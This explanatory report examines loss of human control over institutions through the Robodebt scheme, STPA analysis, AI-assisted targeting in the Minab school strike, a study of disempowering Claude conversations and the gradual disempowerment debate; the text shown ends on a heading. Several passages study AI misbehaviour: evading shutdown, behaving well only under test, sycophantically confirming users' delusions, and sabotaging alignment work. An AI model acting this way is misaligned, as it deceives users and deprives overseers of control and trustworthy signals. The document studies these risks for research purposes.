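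Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Commission and found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. DHS had reason to know that averaging was unreliable before the scheme began. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, but the result should have stopped anyone from treating an average as proof of a debt.

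### How a mismatch became a debt

DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years, but had used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough for DHS to raise a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

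The government wanted to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of that was to come from Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. By late 2016 DHS was sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

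Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people didn't respond at all, so the system averaged their income.

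This also undermined DHS's evidence that the scheme was working. DHS said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent the error rate. The true error rate was probably higher, because the 80 per cent included false debts that averaging had created. Raising more false debts would have increased DHS's figure.

Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued by DHS under the scheme. The Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

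### Warnings inside the government

In late 2014, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare law, was advised by its own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, DHS told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March no longer mentioned averaging and stated that DHS would assess income as before, and Cabinet approved it.

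Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, warned her managers in early 2016 that the process didn't gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. By then newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had begun an inquiry.

DSS officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman. They later handed it over, but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the process to address DSS's concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this finding for years as proof that the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman's failed check therefore made the scheme harder to stop than if there had been no check.

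Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because average income couldn't prove what someone had actually earned. DHS corrected those cases without appealing, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft opinion that the law didn't permit income averaging of this kind. DSS paid for the opinion but never had it finalised.

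The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled DSS officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions couldn't be used as evidence in a criminal court.

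### How claimants ended it

Journalists reported the problem within months of the national launch, but the scheme continued. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, improved some of the procedures. He also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power.

Two claimants who went to court had more effect. In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Government lawyers advised that averaging her income couldn't establish the debt, so DHS recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averages alone couldn't support a debt. The government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that her averaged income was not a valid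 basis for a debt.

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages, and other recipients started a class action the same day. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Claimants could force this because the state still depended on courts and voters for its authority, but it took almost five years from the first legal warning.

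### Mapping who controlled what

Testing Robodebt's software against its specification wouldn't have exposed the main error, because the specification required averaging. More generally, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, looks for this kind of accident. It treats an organisation as a set of controllers, which can be people, institutions or machines. Each gives commands, receives feedback and acts on its beliefs about whatever it controls. An analyst works through four steps:

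1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map the controllers, their commands and their feedback.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why that might happen, such as a false belief or missing feedback.

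One loss in Robodebt was that people paid money they didn't owe. The hazard was that DHS could demand repayment without evidence of what someone had earned in each fortnight. The table maps four of the controllers.

| Controller | Main command | Feedback | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Approve or reject the scheme | A proposal that left out averaging | DHS would assess income as before |
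| DHS leaders | Run, pause or stop the scheme | Staff warnings, tribunal decisions, number of debts raised | In public, that averaging was an established practice; several knew of legal doubts |
| Ombudsman | Criticise the scheme in public | Incomplete papers and a false explanation | The scheme's rules followed the law |
| Tribunal members | Cancel one person's debt | Evidence about that person | An average couldn't prove a debt |

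The map shows why the scheme lasted. Tribunal members understood the fault but could cancel only one debt at a time. Cabinet could have stopped the whole scheme, but the description it had approved hid the fault.

DHS's commands were unsafe in all four ways. It demanded money without proof and failed to stop the scheme when the evidence against it became overwhelming in early 2017. It suspended averaging for people who hadn't completed their reviews, but only from February to August of that year. The government took eight weeks to announce a change after receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion.

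Many of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would repair the feedback. Cabinet would receive the legal advice on a proposal along with the proposal itself, officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal would publish important decisions. For automated decisions, the Commission also recommended a clear way to seek a review, a plain explanation, rules that independent experts could inspect, and a body to audit the systems.

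This exercise doesn't show that STPA would have predicted Robodebt, because it is easy to make a method fit a failure that an inquiry has already explained. STPA is also better at finding missing feedback than at dealing with people who don't want feedback. DHS's leaders had plenty of warnings. With a better map, Cabinet or the Ombudsman might have asked for the right documents, but that would have helped only if officials had answered honestly.

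### Using STPA on loss of control of AI

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to people operating a system that contains AI. The operators monitor what the AI does and can update it, restrict it or shut it down. The paper goes through each part of this loop and lists ways control could fail.

Operators may know they should switch the AI off but be unwilling to, because their organisation depends on it for revenue or essential services. Australia's government was in a similar position once it had budgeted for Robodebt's savings. Operators may also be unable to keep up with a much faster system, or may drop a safeguard after a lucky period without accidents.

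Their beliefs can be wrong too. They might give an AI work beyond its ability, or fail to notice that conditions have changed since they tested it. They might trust a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test, which is the concern with Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI with its own goals might obey only the orders that suit those goals, or reject a shutdown order by treating the person who gave it as an impostor. But an AI could also refuse an order because it correctly saw that obeying would be dangerous, so disobedience alone doesn't prove its goals are bad.

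In the paper's account of gradual decline, weaknesses build up while nothing goes wrong, until some event exposes several of them together. This pattern is especially relevant to slow loss of control. An organisation that fixes only the immediate trigger leaves the other weaknesses in place. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review whenever the system changes. Either could have prompted DHS to examine what it lost when it removed compliance officers from the process.

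The paper tests the method on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages, and reports that it was straightforward to apply. This suggests that the list is usable, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods, since the paper makes no comparison. The test also covers only one simple control loop. It leaves out groups of interacting AI agents and the managers and regulators above the operators. Robodebt's most serious failures were at those upper levels, so the part of the method that an institution most needs is still undeveloped.

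### Maven and the Minab school

Military commanders may have only minutes to correct a mistake, whereas DHS had years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed at least 165 civilians according to The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, and at least 175 people according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Many of them were children. US officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

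The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The public record doesn't establish whether Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target.

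The reported causes mainly involve old information. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Just Security. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems weren't connected.

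Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame people rather than AI, because people maintained the stale data that went into Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if both are right, the software could still have contributed by producing targets so quickly that people had less time to check old records. Whether that happened is unknown.

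The Pentagon's findings might settle this. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### What human approval is worth

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes, according to The Next Web. How much protection this gives depends partly on how much time there is to review each target. If 20 officers were on duty around the clock to review 1,000 suggested targets a day, an officer could spend about 29 minutes on each. With five officers on duty, that would fall to about seven minutes. The actual staffing isn't public.

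Better information can prevent more mistakes than extra time. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are mistakes, 15 because the military's records are out of date and five with problems that a careful reader could see in the file. An unhurried officer catches four of those five and lets 16 mistakes through, while a hurried one catches one and lets 19 through. Recent photographs that exposed two-thirds of the outdated records would stop another ten. An officer who sees only the records that the software used has the same blind spot as the software, much like an AI checker built on the same model as the agent it checks.

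Robodebt shows that restoring a human step can achieve little even when there is no hurry. In 2017 Tudge required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Yet over the three financial years from mid-2017, DHS used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of its debt calculations. The rules still allowed averaging when a recipient hadn't supplied better evidence, so a conscientious employee could follow them and approve a false debt.

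Approval protects people better when the approver can refuse without having to prove the system wrong, and when doubt or silence means that nothing happens. Under Robodebt, by contrast, a recipient who did nothing got a debt. DHS could have waited for fortnightly pay records before raising any debt, but it would have lost much of the promised savings. In a war, the consequences of waiting vary more from case to case. A strike on a naval building can often wait for a new photograph, but a mobile missile launcher may have moved by the time one arrives.

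## What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show about personal judgement

People also hand decisions to AI in private life, where no employer or government tells them to. They ask a chatbot whether a friend has wronged them, what to write to a former partner or whether to leave a job. This matters for control of institutions because voters, officials and board members can direct those institutions only if they can work out what is true and what they want.

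*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was an early attempt to measure how often AI weakens that ability. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research, used 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from the consumer version of Claude during one week in December 2025.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. An AI conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

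Anthropic illustrates this with a user who is having relationship trouble and asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question after hearing only one side, the user may end up with a false belief about the partner, which is reality distortion. Value judgement distortion occurs if Claude says that protecting oneself matters more than talking things through, and the user would normally think the opposite. Action distortion occurs if the user sends an angry message exactly as Claude drafted it, although it isn't what they would have chosen to say.

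Advice disempowers people when it leaves them with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their values. Losing a skill or taking advice isn't disempowering by itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still use GPS to get where they want to go, and patients are usually better off deferring to doctors.

A transcript rarely shows someone's values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether an exchange is the kind of conversation that could distort someone's judgement. Similarly, a doctor who controls both a patient's prescriptions and the patient's understanding of the illness has the potential to disempower the patient, whether or not any harm follows.

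### Rating conversations without reading them

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also wrote summaries, which software sorted into groups. The researchers read descriptions of these groups.

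To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations that users had shared as feedback. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case that Opus rated severe would still count as agreement.

That kind of mistake matters when severe cases are rare. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1 per cent of those that passed the first filter. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in every hundred conversations it read, false alarms would account for nearly the whole total, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. The first filter made the opposite error. In a separate test, it threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate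 or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and it seems safest to read them as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### How often it happened

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
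| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common kind of distortion at the lower levels but the rarest at the highest. This is probably because of how the levels are defined, since someone who lets Claude make their romantic decisions but no others may count only as moderate.

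Even at a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 77,000 of every 100 million conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion.

These figures count conversations, and the number of people affected could be much smaller. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person who had one conversation a day would have about a one in four chance of at least one severe case within a year. More likely, a small group has many severe conversations and most people have none. The study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so its data can't show whether this is true.

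In a typical severe case of reality distortion, a user who suspected that someone was watching them described coincidences and technical glitches, and Claude called each one proof. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, and it rarely made things up. In one group of action distortion conversations, which ran to 50 or 100 exchanges, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, chose the emojis and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seldom pushed back and had usually asked for this kind of help, so Claude was mostly going along with people who wanted to hand over their judgement.

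Signs of actual distortion were rarer. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted in a way that didn't seem to fit their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Opus found no signs of actual distortion in value judgements. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are higher, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice. That is plausible, but they had checked these particular ratings against only a handful of examples.

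### Which conversations carry the most risk

Around 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, and well below 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The share for relationships and lifestyle was about 8 per cent in the paper and 9.5 per cent in Anthropic's summary. It was around 5 or 6 per cent for health and wellness, and about the same for society and culture. These figures include moderate cases, so they aren't comparable with the rate of 1 in 1,300.

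The study also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. Users treated Claude as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900, with some calling it "Master".

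Disempowerment potential generally rose with each of these factors. Part of this link is built into the definitions. A user who tells Claude that its judgement is better than their own shows signs of both authority projection and value judgement distortion, and the same model rated both. The link with vulnerability is harder to explain this way, and it is more worrying because people in a crisis are often least able to check what they are told.

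### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period. It rose most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it.

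People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The share could also rise even if people used Claude for personal matters just as before. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and better models then eliminate 500 that were complaints about broken code. The same 20 would now be among 500, so their share would double from 2 to 4 per cent. A shift away from coding can't explain why the share also rose within the riskiest topics, but a fall in complaints about basic failures there might.

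### Why approval is a flawed signal

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80 per cent of the conversations they rated, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true of all three kinds. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is partly circular because regret was one of the signs Opus used to identify these cases. Approval stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, since someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

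This is a problem if developers train on approval. They often build a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. Suppose 100 people ask for help with an angry message to a sibling. If the chatbot writes it at once, 90 approve immediately but only 50 still approve a week later. If it first asks what they hope to achieve, 75 approve immediately and 70 a week later. Training on the later ratings would favour asking first, but developers mostly have immediate ratings, which favour writing the message at once.

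This is a small version of the gap Christiano describes between what is easy to measure and what people want, a connection Sharma and colleagues make themselves. It also removes some of the balancing feedback that would normally correct a bad product, because satisfied customers don't ask for a fix.

The researchers tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favours disempowering ones. They generated 360 artificial conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. The preference model then selected the answer it scored highest from larger and larger sets of these. If it favoured disempowering answers, it should have selected them more often as the sets grew. Their share stayed roughly flat, which suggests the preference model wasn't making the problem much worse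 but wasn't removing it either.

One test conversation shows how hard this is to judge. An overwhelmed user with a deadline hasn't eaten by early afternoon and begs the AI to decide what to do next. The preference model scored an answer that ordered the user to stop and eat much higher than one that gave the same advice but handed the decision back. Sharma and colleagues label the first answer disempowering, but telling a hungry person to eat seems harmless. They acknowledge that their automated grader sometimes rated identical advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase like "you know best". Users' preference for answers labelled disempowering may partly be a preference for direct answers.

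Developers can also train models on signals other than user approval. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined roughly 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, in 9 per cent of them. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. Across all topics, it was 18 per cent when users argued back.

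Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems, with another copy of Claude grading the answers against the company's written principles. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had found a fault that its users weren't complaining about and apparently reduced it, but much else had changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole drop. A grader built from the same model may also fail to notice that model's mistakes.

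### From one person's judgement to a society's

The data come from one company's product, and other chatbots have different personalities and attract different users. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for the rating model so that others could repeat the work, but nobody appears to have published a replication yet. A replication could use WildChat, a public collection of about 1.04 million ChatGPT conversations that *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used for a different purpose. Those conversations end in May 2024, so they would provide little evidence about current models.

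Even a perfect replication would measure only effects on individuals. Someone who regrets a message to a former partner has lost something, but their loss doesn't make any institution harder to steer. Conversely, the argument that economies, states and cultures could stop depending on people doesn't require anyone's beliefs or values to be distorted.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one link between the two. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their human members mostly accept the AI's judgements, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting human values. The study offers little support for this so far. Such teams already compete in software, where disempowerment potential was lowest, and in business and finance, where it was only about 1 per cent.

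Distorted judgement could also sway elections, but only if it moves many people the same way. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum that would otherwise be tied, and 50,000 of them let a chatbot decide. If its advice splits evenly, the vote stays tied. If it favours one side by 60 to 40, that side wins by 10,000 votes. AI checkers that make correlated errors pose the same danger. But the most common mechanism in the study was Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, which would push people in different directions. That might make compromise harder, but it wouldn't let a chatbot decide elections.

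Better evidence would start with a trial that randomly assigned people to use an AI adviser or not, followed them for a year or more, and then tested how well they made decisions without it. Researchers would also need to study people who make decisions for institutions, such as councillors or judges, and compare what they decide with and without AI. The most telling result would be a shift in a common direction that these people didn't endorse when shown it and found hard to reverse.

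## The argument that economies, states and cultures could stop depending on people

People could lose control of their institutions, even with their judgement intact, if those institutions stopped depending on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition could cause this even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper introduced the term "gradual disempowerment", and much of the later work on the subject extends or disputes its argument.

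### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to governments and markets as well as to AI. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. (Empirical, about the present.)
2. People keep these systems aligned by deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems run on human work. (Empirical, about history.)
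3. If the systems need less human work, both kinds of influence weaken and the results drift away from what people want. (A prediction.)
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. (A prediction, though researchers can partly test it today.)
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. (Empirical as far as the links go, but their future strength is a prediction.)
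6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe. (A forecast combined with a value judgement.)

The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which relies on a distinction between explicit influence, which people exert on purpose by voting or boycotting a company, and implicit influence, which they have because an institution needs them. For example, a bakery opens at seven, without anyone campaigning for it, because customers want bread before work and bakers will get up at four for the pay. A strike combines the two, because workers stop work on purpose but succeed only if their employer needs them.

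Robodebt's victims used explicit influence by going to court. They had already lost a form of implicit influence when automation removed most of the compliance officers who might have noticed that a debt was wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that implicit influence is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence". The lack of such cases also makes the third claim hard to test.

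### The economy

Payments to workers make up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, according to the 2024 figures that Kulveit and colleagues use. The two overlap because workers spend much of what they earn. The economy therefore serves ordinary people largely because they have money to spend, which they have largely because employers need their labour.

AI could replace people in the economy both by doing their work and by choosing what to buy. Employers would gain because they could copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. The change can start before AI is able to do the work. If students and companies expect machines to take over a profession, they stop investing in training for it, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation more attractive.

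Wages might rise for years before falling. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero. In the model, wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete.

To see how this could happen, suppose every product takes one day of work, spread over many tasks that all have to be done. Without machines, 100 people make 100 products a day and earn one each. Machines then become able to do as much work each day as 400 people, but only on the tasks that engineers have automated.

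| Share of tasks automated | Products per day | Daily wage, in products |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 75% | 400 | 4 |
| Just under 80% | Almost 500 | Almost 5 |
| 90% | 500 | 1 |

Up to 80 per cent, there is more machine work available than anyone can use, and human work is what limits production. Each product needs less human time, so each hour of that time is worth more. Beyond 80 per cent, the tasks that only people can do no longer keep 100 people busy. The others have to compete with machines, and everybody's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. Output is higher than ever, but workers now receive only a fifth of it. (The example exaggerates the change, because the machines' owners earn nothing before the turning point.)

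The turning point comes later if owners build more machines. With 900 days' worth of machine work, it would come at 90 per cent. If a tenth of all tasks also had to be done by people, for example because patients insisted on human nurses, wages would never fall. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on AI replacing people at nearly everything, which is a much stronger assumption than replacing them at most things. But if they are right, rising wages are little reassurance, because wages would peak just before they collapsed.

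### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff public offices and mostly obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make states more responsive. A ruler who wants skilled taxpayers and motivated soldiers has a reason to offer schools and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order.

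AI could supply states with revenue, officials and eventually soldiers. Rulers would gain AI systems that don't take bribes or build up a following, and surveillance that could stop a protest before it grew. Democratic governments also have respectable reasons to automate, such as cheaper services and the fear of falling behind a rival country.

Rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens' taxes, are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. These two countries are better evidence that a state can look after people while giving them little say. Norway, which was a democracy long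 before it found oil, has remained one. Income that doesn't come from citizens seems to make it easier for rulers to ignore them, but strong institutions can survive it. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, so none shows what would happen if a government could replace those workers too.

### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this roughly limited how harmful a culture could become, because communities that adopted ruinous ideas tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting the people who adopt it.

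The companies that sell AI companions gain from this change, and so do many of their customers, since few people get unlimited patience and affection from other humans. The paper's best example of an idea that spreads through machines is Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, though nobody had chosen to preserve it.

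*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never notice a cultural loss, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. People can see a drop in wages on their payslips, but they may not recognize a change in their own tastes as a loss. The worry is reasonable, but the claim is almost impossible to refute, because people could be content whether their culture serves them or has reshaped what they want. The measured effects on individual Claude users don't settle the question either.

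### Losing a share and losing everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before or better, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on dividends or benefits while AI directs most spending | AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy |
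| State | Elections continue, but officials rely on AI for laws that voters can't follow | The state treats citizens as a problem to manage, and protest is useless |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture made mostly by AI | AI systems spread ideas that harm people, who can't understand or resist them |

Suppose people's total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 2,000. Their share of all income falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. If competition for land and energy then makes necessities five times as expensive, their income buys only 40 per cent as many necessities as before.

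Relative disempowerment might be pleasant, and many people already live happily with very little influence over their country's economy. Kulveit and colleagues still count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most resources to ends it had chosen. People with a tenth of the income and no bargaining power would also find it much harder to stop the slide from the first outcome to the second.

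### How one loss could cause another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures can undermine the checks on one another just as well as they can enforce them. Governments regulate companies and voters replace governments, but companies can also influence both governments and voters. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

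Using one system to correct another can also move the problem from one to the other. If AI replaces workers and the government replaces their wages with benefits, citizens have enough to live on, but the government gains economic leverage over them and they lose the leverage they had over it. The economy, the state and culture also all face pressure to replace people with cheaper alternatives, so a system that is supposed to correct the others may itself stop depending on people before it can do so.

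*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this argument into a scenario set around 2049. In the scenario, politicians focus on visible emergencies while people's economic role slowly erodes. Elections still take place, but representatives approve what algorithms recommend. The scenario describes how these losses could combine, without evidence that they will.

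How much an initial loss of influence grows depends on the strength of the links between the systems. Suppose that for each point of influence people lose in one system, they lose another 0.2 points in each of the other two. An initial loss of 10 points then grows to a total of about 17 across all three and stops. At 0.4 the total grows to 50, and at 0.5 or more it never stops growing. Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that the links exist, but they don't estimate their strength. They also don't explain why systems that now serve people fairly well wouldn't reinforce one another in doing so.

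### If every AI served its user faithfully

Part of this would happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. A shipping company's AI would help the company replace its clerks, and a tax office's AI would help the tax office, but neither would serve the clerks' interests. If AI can do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, competition alone is enough to end most people's wages and the bargaining power that goes with them.

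Some people may keep power, because somebody still owns the shipping company and its AI obeys them. This is Tom Davidson's central objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

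In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho separately raises a similar worry. He explores what he calls a tail risk, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Kulveit replied to Davidson online that their dispute depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that served humanity's considered wishes would prevent the problem, but one that only did what its developer wants and approves would not. Kulveit argued that institutions will align their AI to themselves. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, and ministers would gradually be reduced to signing what it produces. Or it might serve the president personally, which would be a step towards dictatorship.

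Davidson asked why ministers in the first case wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. One reply in the discussion was that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century and leaves their AI in charge afterwards, because any leader who refused would fall behind those who accepted. That could happen, but very few people would have to agree to prevent it, and they would have more to lose than anyone else. Davidson's argument is stronger on this point. Competition among faithful systems plausibly leads to a small, powerful elite, but competition alone isn't enough to remove that elite as well.

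Partial safety could be that additional factor. Suppose AI systems manage most people's capital, and each year 2 per cent of the capital people still control goes to uses that no human chose, because the systems deviate slightly from what their owners want in ways the owners can't measure. After about 34 years, people control only half of the original capital. This happens without any system rebelling, and rich owners lose control at the same rate as poor ones.

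Davidson sketches a version of this and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. Firms gain an advantage from using AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. People come to believe that AI may pursue its own projects, partly because that belief excuses what they are already doing. They also buy AI products that play down the danger. The minority who object deploy less AI and lose ground.

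This depends on AI staying partly safe for a long time, which may not happen. Davidson expects companies to set millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems are reasonably honest, they should fix the remaining faults. If they sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. In the example above, people lose 6 per cent of their capital if a fault lasts three years and 45 per cent if it lasts thirty. The argument that everyone could gradually lose control therefore assumes faults that are too small to prompt a repair and that last for decades.

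### Ownership, votes and advice

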